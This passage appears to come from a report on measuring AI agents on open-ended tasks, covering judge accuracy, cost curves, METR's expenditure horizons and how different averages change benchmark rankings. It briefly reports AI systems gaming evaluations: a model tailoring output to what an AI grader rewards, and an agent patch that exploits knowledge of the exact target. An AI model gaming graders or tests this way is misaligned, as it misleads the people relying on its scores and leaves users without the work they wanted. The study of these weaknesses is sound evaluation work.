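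Random drawing gives only a lower bound on the score of a good solution. If none of a million random programs ran as fast as C's, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million do. C would then score at least 18 bits, but its true score could be 20 or 2,000. *A universal score for optimizers* suggests drawing mostly good solutions and then correcting for the bias, but this requires a better optimizer than the one being tested, which doesn't exist for the best agent.

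The score also depends on what counts as a separate solution. Counting the van's two overweight loads as solutions raises the $92 load's score from 2.58 bits to 3. This choice matters much more for computer programs, since renaming a variable produces a new program that does the same thing.

Another problem is that an agent can raise its score just by repeating the same choice. Suppose an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and earns that many points. Three of the ten choices earn at least 8, so picking 8 scores 1.74 bits. If the agent plays twice and picks 8 both times, only 15 of the 100 possible pairs do as well, and the score rises to 2.74 bits. After a third 8, it is 3.57 bits. One reader of the post proposed drawing random programs, with short programs more likely, instead of random lists of choices. "Always pick 9" is a short program that beats this agent, and it keeps a fixed share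 of the draws however long the game lasts, so the agent's score can't grow forever. That version can't be computed exactly, even in principle.

Another reader objected that the formula ignores the size of the gains, as all rankings do. An agent that takes the 0.9 option when its choices are worth 0, 0.9 and 1 gets the same score as an agent that takes the 0.1 option when its choices are worth 0, 0.1 and 1.

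A practical version replaces all possible solutions with samples from one fixed AI model. For AHC058, Wizwand lists the best of 25,600 attempts by the open model gpt-oss-120b. That result is about 9% below the best human's, and Sakana AI's agent beat it easily. If the attempts were independent, fewer than about 3 in 25,600 would match the agent, which puts the agent at least 13 bits above the model. This can be calculated in practice, unlike a uniform draw over all programs, but the result is specific to gpt-oss-120b.

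### GDPval and comparisons with professionals

Many useful outputs have no natural measure such as running time. OpenAI's *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public. Each task requires a finished piece of work. In one, an audio technician must draw a stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and loudspeaker labeled. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one.

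GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and in a later update the best model reached roughly 74% with ties counted as successes. Under that scoring, a figure above 50% doesn't by itself show that a model is better. If two equally skilled professionals tied 30% of the time, each would "win or tie" 65% of comparisons. Counting a tie as half a win would put equal skill at exactly 50%.

Win rates against professionals become less informative as models improve. If two models win 217 and 219 of 220 comparisons, their Elo leads over the professionals are 744 and 936 points, so a difference of almost 200 points depends on only two judgments.

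Comparing models directly avoids this. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lets models use a computer and the web on GDPval tasks, and calculates Elo ratings from blind comparisons of their work. In November 2026 the leading entries were Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856, each with an uncertainty of around 26 points. A 9-point lead implies a win rate of only 51%, so the three belong in one tier. The scale sets one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, which means Opus 5.5 should beat that version about 82% of the time. No professionals are rated, so the scores don't show how the models compare with people.

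OpenAI found that departments where GPT-5.6 improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of frontier models faster, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). A correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with so few departments, so it is weak evidence that a model's wins predict how much people want to use it.

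### Judging research proposals

For some work, experts disagree about which of two outputs is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question.

At first, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. They then met in twos to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

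When researchers reported strong confidence in their revised scores, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only these high-confidence scores, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least 2 points. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained, and they estimate human agreement on them at 77%. This estimate often relies on scores that different people gave to the two proposals. It rises to 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both.

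The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the other models scored close to chance. The intervals extend about 10 points either way, which is too wide to rank most of the models. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

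Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count them among the leading models on general tests of agents. Skill at other tasks therefore doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment. The lowest score was about 41%, which could be bad luck on 92 pairs. A score reliably far below 50% would be informative, because reversing that model's answers would produce a good judge.

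One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that researchers had spent about 10 minutes per proposal, noted that the models could not search the web, and doubted that either could form a considered opinion under those conditions. Fable 5's score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most. A longer test might raise both the human and the model scores.

Even a perfect judge would not score 100%, because some labels are wrong. Suppose that each proposal pair has a right answer, and that two researchers each find it with probability q, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

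$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.77$$

which gives q ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would then match 87% of the labels, and would look wrong on the other 13%. The calculation doesn't apply where the disagreement is about values and no right answer exists.

### When judges can no longer tell

Agents' work becomes harder to judge as it improves. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects AI systems to take on high-stakes tasks where people will be unable to evaluate their performance. Scores in a ranking based on human judgments would then level off even if the agents kept improving.

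Suppose agent Y's work really is better than X's on 90% of tasks. The table shows the Elo lead that Y would get from judges of different accuracy.

| How often the judge picks the better work | Y's win rate | Y's Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 |
| 95% | 86% | 315 |
| 60% | 58% | 56 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

If the judge is right 60% of the time, Y's measured lead shrinks to less than a sixth of its real size. An observer might conclude that progress had slowed, when the judge's errors had caused the smaller lead. If those errors are random, more comparisons can still establish that Y is better, though not by how much. They can't establish even that if the judge is right only 50% of the time.

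Systematic errors are worse, because more comparisons make the wrong answer look more certain. If a judge prefers longer reports, the agent that writes the longest ones will rise in the ranking, and its error bars will narrow as comparisons accumulate. Using an AI model as the judge makes comparisons cheap, but agents can tailor their work to its fixed preferences. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

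Evaluators can test a judge on pairs where they know the answer. They might add a serious error to a good report and check whether the judge prefers the original, or show the judge C's and D's code and ask which program runs faster. A judge who fails these tests shouldn't rank the agents. Passing is weaker evidence, because a planted error may be easier to notice than the difference between two excellent reports.

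Ranking C and D themselves doesn't require a judge. A person who understands neither program can time both and learn that D's is faster, even if no human could have written either one.

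## Counting the time and money behind a score

Timing C's and D's programs shows which is faster, but not how much each agent spent writing its program. If C spent $100 on a program that runs in 2 seconds and D spent $10,000 on one that runs in 1.8 seconds, many users would prefer C. With another $9,900 to spend, C might also have beaten D. Results on open-ended tasks often keep improving as agents spend more, so a raw score depends on the budget as well as the agent.

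Even the ranking of agents can depend on when the evaluator stops them. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 AI models on the speedrun's optimizer track, where fewer training steps are better. It lists each model's best result overall beside its best at the 24-hour mark.

| Model | Steps, best after 24 hours | Steps, final best | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
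| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 |

After a day, Sonnet 5 was 60 steps ahead of Opus 4.8, but it finished 87 steps behind. Fable 5 led both after a day and at the end. Its lead over Opus 5 grew from 35 steps to 194, but it also worked three times as long.

A step count also leaves out the cost of computing. The two agents in Prime Intellect's May project on this track used about 14,000 hours of NVIDIA H200 processor time. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $42,000, before any charge for the AI models.

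### Score curves

A score curve shows the best result reached for each amount of money, time or computation spent. The table gives invented curves for the 100-second program. The expert costs $100 an hour, so $800 pays for the eight hours the expert takes to produce the 20-second version from the running example. J is an AI agent and K is a later one.

| Money spent | Expert | Agent J | Agent K |
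|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 90 s | 40 s | 12 s |
| $200 | 70 s | 25 s | 8 s |
| $400 | 40 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| $800 | 20 s | 18 s | 3 s |
| $1,600 | 16 s | 16 s | 2 s |
| $3,200 | 12 s | 15 s | 1.8 s |

On a graph of running time against money spent, J's curve drops steeply and then flattens. The expert's curve falls slowly at first, because the expert has to understand the code, but it keeps falling and crosses J's at $1,600. The experts and agents in RE-Bench showed the same pattern in 2024. K's curve is below both at every point.

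METR has compared several ways to reduce such curves to a single number. The most common is to report the score at a fixed budget. At $200, J's program takes 25 seconds and the expert's takes 70. At $3,200, J's takes 15 and the expert's takes 12, so the ranking depends on the budget. The choice of budget matters less once the curves flatten. J's last $1,600 of spending made its program only 1 second faster, so another evaluator could pick a somewhat different budget and get almost the same score for J.

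A horizontal line shows the spending needed to reach a fixed score. Reaching 20 seconds costs $400 with J and $800 with the expert. Hansen and colleagues prefer a version of this comparison that fixes a target and counts the attempts needed to reach it. In Prime Intellect's runs, Fable 5 needed at most a day to reach 3,010 steps, a better result than Opus 4.8 reached in three days.

When an agent misses a fixed target, there is no figure for what reaching it would cost. J never gets down to 12 seconds in the table, and nobody can tell whether it would need $5,000 or would never get there. Dollar costs also change with prices. If J's provider halved its prices, J would reach 20 seconds for $200 without being any better at optimization.

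Measuring a whole curve is harder than measuring one point. An agent told it has $3,200 may begin with slow, ambitious experiments, so its result after $200 can be worse than that of an agent told it has only $200. Ideally, the evaluator tells people and agents their budget in advance and runs each budget separately, which costs more than reading every point from one long run. A curve of best results also never gets worse, so if a program's measured time is too low by chance, the error stays in the curve until someone times the program again.

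### Converting results into human time

The expert's curve can convert J's running time into hours of human work. In the simplest version, a pass/fail test, the evaluator picks a result that a person reached after a known time and checks whether the agent beat it. With $800, J reaches 18 seconds, which beats the result the expert reached after 8 hours but not the 12 seconds the expert reached after 32 hours. METR's time horizon combines many such pass/fail results.

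A continuous version uses the expert's whole curve of results over time. The expert's program took 20 seconds after 8 hours of work and 16 seconds after 16 hours. J's 18 seconds is halfway between them, so its human-equivalent time is about 12 hours. An agent whose program took 19.9 seconds would also beat the expert's eight-hour result, but its human-equivalent time would be only 8.2 hours. Because the continuous version records such differences, it can tell two agents apart with fewer runs. It also needs more human data, since the evaluator has to know how the expert's program improved over time.

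The result still depends on the agent's budget. With $100, J reaches 40 seconds, equivalent to 4 hours of the expert's work. The claim that J does 12 hours of human work is therefore incomplete unless it includes the $800 budget.

### Where the curves cross

METR's expenditure horizon, which uses both curves in full, is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. J's horizon is $1,600, so it is better to hire J with less money than that and the expert with more. An agent that does worse than a person at every budget has a horizon of $0.

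Running J twice at $1,600 a run, or $3,200 in total, would keep it ahead of the expert only if the second run found new improvements. If J is good at certain kinds of optimization and bad at others, the first run makes most of the improvements J can find, and the second run repeats them or adds very little. The expert can look for other kinds of improvement.

The horizon is sensitive to the price of human work. If the expert charged $200 an hour, $3,200 would pay for only 16 hours of work, which would produce a program that runs in 16 seconds. J's program would still be ahead at 15 seconds, so J's horizon would be more than $3,200, even though neither J nor the expert had performed differently. Measurement errors can also change the horizon when the two curves are nearly parallel, because a small shift in either curve can move the crossing a long way.

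Relative cost at a fixed score is the expert's cost divided by the agent's. For J, this ratio is 4 at a score of 40 seconds ($400 against $100) and 2 at 20 seconds, and J has no cost advantage at 16 seconds. A single ratio would describe J at every score only if J's cost curve were the expert's curve with every cost divided by the same number.

A manager may care more about the money saved. J reaches 25 seconds for $200, while the expert would need about $700, so using J saves about $500. Spending another $200 on J would replace only $100 more of the expert's work. The manager should therefore stop J at about $200, far below the expenditure horizon of $1,600, and give its program to the expert. This assumes that J hasn't made the remaining improvements harder for the expert to find.

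### When agents win at every budget

K does better than the expert at every budget in the table, and several of these measures stop working.

| Measure | Agent J | Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Running time with $800 | 18 s | 3 s |
| Cost of reaching 20 s | $400 | Under $100 |
| Beats the expert's 8-hour result with $800 | Yes | Yes |
| Human-equivalent time with $800 | 12 hours | More than 32 hours |
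| Expenditure horizon | $1,600 | None |
| Relative cost at 12 s | Unknown | 32 |
| Relative cost at 2 s | Unknown | Unknown |

K has no expenditure horizon because its curve never crosses the expert's. Its human-equivalent time has only a lower limit because the expert never reached 3 seconds. With more paid hours, the expert might get there or might run out of ideas at 9 seconds. The pass mark can still be used to score K, but J and K get the same result.

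Relative cost stays useful longer. The expert spent $3,200 to reach 12 seconds and K spent $100, so the ratio of human cost to K's cost is 32. The ratio can't be calculated at 2 seconds because no person has achieved that result. It can therefore show how cheaply K reproduces human work, but not how far K goes beyond it. A later agent that reached 12 seconds for $50 would have a ratio of 64, even if it could never get below 10 seconds.

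Agents can still be compared with each other, even if no expert has reached the same score. K needed $1,600 to reach 2 seconds, so a successor that reached it for $400 would cost a quarter as much.

### Human-time marks in Claude's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document describing its tests, with each new Claude model. For AI research tasks, it compares the model's result with a mark based on what a person achieved in a stated time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Claude Mythos Preview matched or beat the mark on two of the three tasks where the mark represented more than 40 hours of expert work. This does not show that the model can do every job that takes a person a week.

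In one task, a model has to speed up the training of a smaller AI model. Data Science Dojo lists speedups of 32.64-fold for Claude Opus 4.8, 60.81-fold for Mythos Preview and 69.61-fold for Claude Mythos 5. If the pass mark were a human's tenfold speedup, all three would receive the same passing score. To measure how many hours a human would need to match the 69.61-fold speedup, someone would have to keep working until they reached it, which might never happen.

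Despite results like these, Anthropic has not concluded that its models can replace its researchers. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the model's AI research abilities as comparable to Mythos 5's but "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates that model as equal to Mythos 5.1 or slightly above it. On its internal measures, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

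To evaluate the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task whose score isn't limited by a pass mark. METR had also used this task for Opus 5.5 and describes it as a constrained version of the public contest. Mythos 5.2 did well enough for METR to consider it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

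### The price of a 1% speedup

In July 2026, METR published expenditure horizons for AI agents on the main NanoGPT speedrun. METR first had to work out what human progress cost, because nobody had recorded the contributors' hours.

METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. They estimated that they had spent 142 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or 14 to 15 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but its total for the six records from the interviews was about 37% too low. Correcting for that raised the average to 16 hours. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

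The correction relies on only six records, and its 95% interval alone puts the cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. The estimate also leaves out work that is hard to assign to one record. One contributor, with 18 records in a year, reported spending about 500 hours that year thinking and chatting about the speedrun. Divided equally, that would add 28 hours to each record, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The estimate also excludes the work of researchers whose papers supplied some of the ideas.

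Estimating effort from the finished code is especially unreliable. One contributor spent 40 hours reading and experimenting before making a small change, but Opus 4.6's estimate for the work was about 7 hours.

The cost per 1% stayed fairly stable while the record fell from 3 minutes to a minute and a half, so METR could draw the human curve as a straight line. METR doubts the cost would stay the same over a much wider range. Before the record reached 3 minutes, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, each 1% cost around $200.

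For the agents' curves, METR started six AI models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. It had first tried a record from 2024, but Opus 4.7 recognized the contest and applied later improvements from memory. Each agent could use 32 NVIDIA H100 processors and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. METR then retimed each promising program more than 40 times.

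The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports gains of about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were timing noise. The horizons ranged from $0 for those two to $3,300 for Opus 4.8, the spending at which it and a person would each have gained about 1.3%. Opus 4.8 gained only about 0.2% more from the rest of its budget, while $10,000 of human labor would have produced a gain of about 4%.

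That comparison counts the agents' computing costs but not the people's. The omission probably matters little, because the contributor with 18 records spent only about $3,000 on computing for all of them. The agents' experiments, by contrast, made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup encouraged waste by giving agents constant access to so many processors.

The assumed human cost has a much larger effect. METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher figure.

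| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' programs are the same in every row, but multiplying the human cost by ten multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120, and the two models rank in the opposite order in the first row. The $14,400 is more than a run was allowed to spend, so that comparison extrapolates beyond the data. The measured gains of 1% and 1.5% are much more reliable than any of the horizons.

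Some of those gains were worth less than others. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change froze part of the model once its loss neared the target, a trick that depends on knowing the exact target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings.

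Starting from the March record may have made the agents look weaker. That record already included some improvements found by AI, so earlier agents may have taken the gains that were easiest for agents to find. The horizon would probably have been longer on a program that only people had optimized.

The horizons are also out of date because, as The Decoder points out, the study did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Prime Intellect's runs suggest that newer models could make a large difference. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the 3,290-step baseline and the 2,600-step human result, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and Fable 5 closed 82%. Those runs had different lengths and counted training steps instead of seconds, so they can't be converted into expenditure horizons, but they are a strong reason not to treat $3,300 as the limit for current agents.

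### An earlier model as the yardstick

METR's runs measured agents working alone, but researchers usually work with AI. One way to measure how much AI helps them is to compare work done with and without it. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced software developers take 20% longer. When it tried again with newer tools, more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. This made the comparison unreliable, because if the developers who benefit most from AI stay away, the experiment will underestimate the benefit.

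Two other problems made the data less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably affected who volunteered. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long they had spent on any one task.

In the November 2026 pilot with the fine-tuning script, METR gave every participant an AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

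This ratio compares the human hours two groups need to reach the same score, with people using Opus 4.6 as the baseline instead of unaided experts. It is defined even when no unaided expert could match either group, because the target is a result the Opus 4.6 group reached. It measures the improvement from one model to the next, but not how much either model helps compared with no AI.

Evaluators could repeat the comparison whenever a better model appears. Suppose people using Fable 5's successor needed four hours to match Fable 5's eight-hour result, making them twice as fast. This ratio applies to Fable 5's eight-hour result, while the earlier ratio of 1.8 applies to Opus 4.6's, which is worse. People using the successor would therefore be 3.6 times (1.8 × 2) as fast as people using Opus 4.6 only if each model's advantage were the same at both results. A third group could test this by using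 Opus 4.6 until it matched Fable 5's result, though that might take far more than eight hours.

Counting only human hours can make a model look cheaper than it is. If people with Fable 5 reached the target sooner by running ten times as many experiments, they would still appear 1.8 times as fast, but the work might cost more in total. An evaluator would therefore need to record spending on AI models and processors as well as working time. Running Fable 5 alone on the same script would show what the person added. If the model reached the target by itself for the same money, the 4.4 hours of human work would have added nothing.

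METR describes the study as a pilot, and one script is too little to establish a general speedup for AI researchers. An older model also can't serve as the baseline forever, because its provider may withdraw it. And if newer models become much better, people may refuse to work with Opus 4.6, just as they now refuse to work without AI.

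## Combining many tasks into one result

Benchmarks combine results from many tasks because success on one is weak evidence of general skill. The choice of average matters more when scores have no ceiling. If each of 100 tasks is scored from 0 to 1, no task can add more than 0.01 to the average. Without a ceiling, a single score of 901 raises the average to 10 when the other 99 scores are all 1.

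In ALE-Bench's contests, a few tasks can dominate the total. On one problem, the raw scores span four orders of magnitude. When Dong and colleagues averaged linear normalized scores, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the total, compared with 11% for log-ratio scores.

### Five kinds of average

Suppose we divide the expert's running time on each task by the agent's. A ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert, and 2 means its program is twice as fast. For ratios s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub>, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are

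$$A=\frac{s_1+\dots+s_n}{n},\qquad G=(s_1s_2\cdots s_n)^{1/n},\qquad H=\frac{n}{\frac1{s_1}+\dots+\frac1{s_n}}$$

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the ratios and exponentiates the result. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals, which here are running times relative to the expert's, and then inverts the result. The median is the middle ratio, and the interquartile mean is the arithmetic mean after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the ratios.

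Suppose an agent matches the expert on 100 tasks. On one more task, its program is either a thousand times slower or a thousand times faster than the expert's.

| Average of 101 ratios | Last ratio is 0.001 | Last ratio is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.99 | 10.89 |
| Geometric mean | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.09 | 1.01 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Interquartile mean | 1 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean barely changes with the single failure but makes the single success look like an elevenfold advantage. The harmonic mean does the reverse. The geometric mean changes by about 7% in either case. The median and the interquartile mean are stable because they ignore both extremes, but an agent could fail completely on almost a quarter of the tasks without lowering its interquartile mean.

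These averages apply to plain ratios. Log-ratio scores are already logarithms, so their arithmetic mean treats large and small ratios much as the geometric mean does.

### Ratios or total time

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommend the geometric mean for normalized results and warn that the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions. Suppose agent L's versions of two programs take 10 and 40 seconds, while agent M's take 20 seconds each. With L as the reference, M's speed ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25. With M as the reference, L's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which have the same mean, so each agent appears 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1 with either reference.

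Changing a task's reference multiplies every agent's geometric mean by the same factor, so the agents' ranking stays the same. This is useful when designers replace references that agents have beaten.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track how long the work takes. Someone who runs both programs once waits 50 seconds with L's versions and 40 with M's, so M is better for that person even though the geometric means are equal. Smith's own example has three computers and two programs of 100 million operations each.

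| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Second program | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean speed (million operations per second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 has by far the highest arithmetic mean, yet it takes 25 times as long as computer 3 to finish. Only the harmonic mean agrees with total time, because for programs of equal size it equals total operations divided by total time. Smith therefore recommends the harmonic mean for speeds and advises normalizing only after combining the tasks.

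That advice works well for a known workload, such as the programs a company runs every night, but a benchmark's tasks are usually a sample of problems that nobody runs together. In SWE-fficiency, the timed workloads average 4.5 seconds but the longest takes 257, so if the times were added up, one of the 498 tasks would account for about 12% of the total. Tasks measured in different units can't be combined until someone normalizes them.

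### How GSO and SWE-fficiency score agents

GSO and SWE-fficiency both use the harmonic mean, but at different stages. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) takes the harmonic mean of the speedups on each task's several speed tests. The agent passes a task if its patch is correct and reaches 95% of the human speedup on this measure. The final score is the share of the 102 tasks passed, so each task counts for about 1%.

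Averaging speedups with the harmonic mean helps keep a large gain on one test from hiding a loss on another. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another a tenth as fast, the geometric mean of the speedups is 10, but the harmonic mean is about 0.2, a fivefold slowdown.

They also considered lowering the geometric mean when speedups vary widely, using the formula

$$\exp\left(\mu-\tfrac12\gamma\sigma^2\right)$$

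where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the logarithms of the speedups and γ sets the size of the penalty. They rejected it because a large gain shouldn't count against an agent. With two tests, one of them unchanged, and γ = 1, the score peaks when the other test is 7.4 times as fast. A 55-fold speedup scores no better than no speedup at all.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gives each task a graded score, the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made a program 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 0.24. A patch that breaks the software counts as no change, so here it would get 1/5, or 0.2. The benchmark raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, then takes the harmonic mean over all 498 tasks.

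Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.225 means that if each of the experts' programs took 1 second to run, the model's versions would take about 4.4 times as long in total. Opus 4.5 still beat the expert on 43% of tasks and improved on the original program in another 47%, so the low score does not mean that it did poorly on most tasks.

A few tasks explain the difference. In the harmonic mean, each task adds the reciprocal of its ratio to the denominator. Matching the expert adds 1, while a result at the floor adds 1,000. Doubling the expert's speed reduces that 1 to 0.5, and no speed can reduce it below 0. A single result at the floor therefore keeps the whole score below 0.5, however fast the other 497 programs are. Ma and colleagues chose a ratio instead of a pass rate so that scores could keep rising after agents surpass experts, but with the harmonic mean, even one very low ratio can prevent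 that rise.

A good patch can also get the floor score. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000-fold. An agent that made that program 200 times as fast would have a ratio of 0.0008, which the floor would raise to 0.001, the same score as an agent that changed nothing.

### When ten tasks decide a ranking

Chen and colleagues measured how much these rules affect rankings, using public results up to April 30, 2026. Eight submissions appeared on both leaderboards, each combining the same agent software with a different model. Of the 28 possible pairs of submissions, 9 were ordered differently on the two leaderboards. The table shows five of the eight submissions, with ranks in parentheses.

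| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency, floor of 0.5 | SWE-fficiency, median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% (1) | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% (2) | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% (3) | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% (4) | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 0.993 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% (7) | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 0.950 |

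The ten worst of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each submission's score. One task, with a ratio of 0.00134, carried a third of the weight in Opus 4.5's score, which would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.225 without that task.

Chen and colleagues then raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that the worst possible result adds 2 to the denominator instead of 1,000. Six of the eight submissions changed rank. Going by the published ranks, the number of disagreements with GSO fell from 9 to 3. They don't propose 0.5 as the right floor, and it would give an agent that achieved 49% of the expert's speedup the same score as one that achieved almost nothing.

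The leaderboards disagree partly because of the scoring rule, but also because of the tasks and how well each agent did on them. When Chen and colleagues scored SWE-fficiency by the share of tasks on which an agent reached the expert's speed, roughly as GSO does, 6 pairs still disagreed. Using the harmonic mean for both benchmarks increased the disagreements to 11.

Dong and colleagues found that SWE-fficiency's official score also separates agents poorly. It put all seven models they examined in a single tier, whereas counting the tasks on which a model reached the expert's speed produced four tiers. Averaging graded scores across tasks can therefore lose more information than reducing each task to pass or fail.

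The best of ten submissions on each task matched or beat the reference on 384 of the 450 tasks that remained after the replays. On the other 66, the best patch was always correct and typically reached 85% to 88% of the reference's speedup. No single submission came close to this. Among the eight shared submissions, none beat the expert on more than 259 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks. A user who can run several agents and keep the fastest valid program would therefore do much better than any of the agents' separate scores suggest.

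### The case for heavy penalties

A severe penalty makes sense when a bad result does damage that good results elsewhere can't offset. If an agent's patches go into a library that millions of people use, making one common function a thousand times slower could waste more time than hundreds of small improvements save. Shetty and colleagues want their average to reveal such losses, and Chen and colleagues accept that strong penalties suit some users.

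SWE-fficiency's penalty doesn't closely match the harm a patch does, though. A patch that breaks a program gets a ratio of 0.83 if the expert made that program 1.2 times as fast. A patch that leaves a program unchanged gets 0.001 if the expert made it a thousand times as fast, although its users are no worse off. A valid patch that slows a program down even scores lower than a patch that breaks it, provided both are above the floor.

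The low ratio is still a fair measure for someone choosing between hiring the expert and using the agent, because the agent's version would take a thousand times as long. The share of invalid patches, 9% for Opus 4.5 and 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is more informative for someone worried about broken software.

### AlgoTune

AlgoTune consists of 154 tasks in which an agent speeds up numerical functions, such as those that compress a file or solve an optimization problem. According to Epoch AI, the agent can edit, time and test its code until it uses up a fixed budget, and the benchmark keeps the fastest valid version. Each task's speedup is measured against an implementation from a popular software library. The score is the harmonic mean of these speedups, so 1 means no improvement.

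On the *AlgoTune* leaderboard, o4-mini scores 1.72, DeepSeek R1 1.70 and GPT-5 1.67. If all the reference functions took equal time, a score of 1.72 would mean finishing the whole set in 42% less time. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Agents already beat most of AlgoTune's references. Dong and colleagues found a speedup of at least 1.1 in 70.6% of the published runs from 18 models. The choice of average determines how much further speedups raise the combined score. Suppose an agent makes half of the functions 10 times as fast and can't improve the other half, perhaps because they are already optimal. Suppose a later agent makes the first half 100 times as fast.

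| Average speedup | First agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 | 10 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 1.98 |

The harmonic mean of the speedups stays below 2 if half of the functions are unchanged. The score could therefore stay nearly flat despite large gains on the tasks that can still be improved. The arithmetic mean has the opposite problem, because it depends almost entirely on the tasks with the largest speedups, which are often the ones with the weakest references.

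### Uncertainty in the total

An average needs an interval that shows how much it could have changed by chance. A common way to get one is the bootstrap, which resamples the tasks thousands of times, allowing repeats, and calculates the average each time. The middle 95% of those averages gives the interval.

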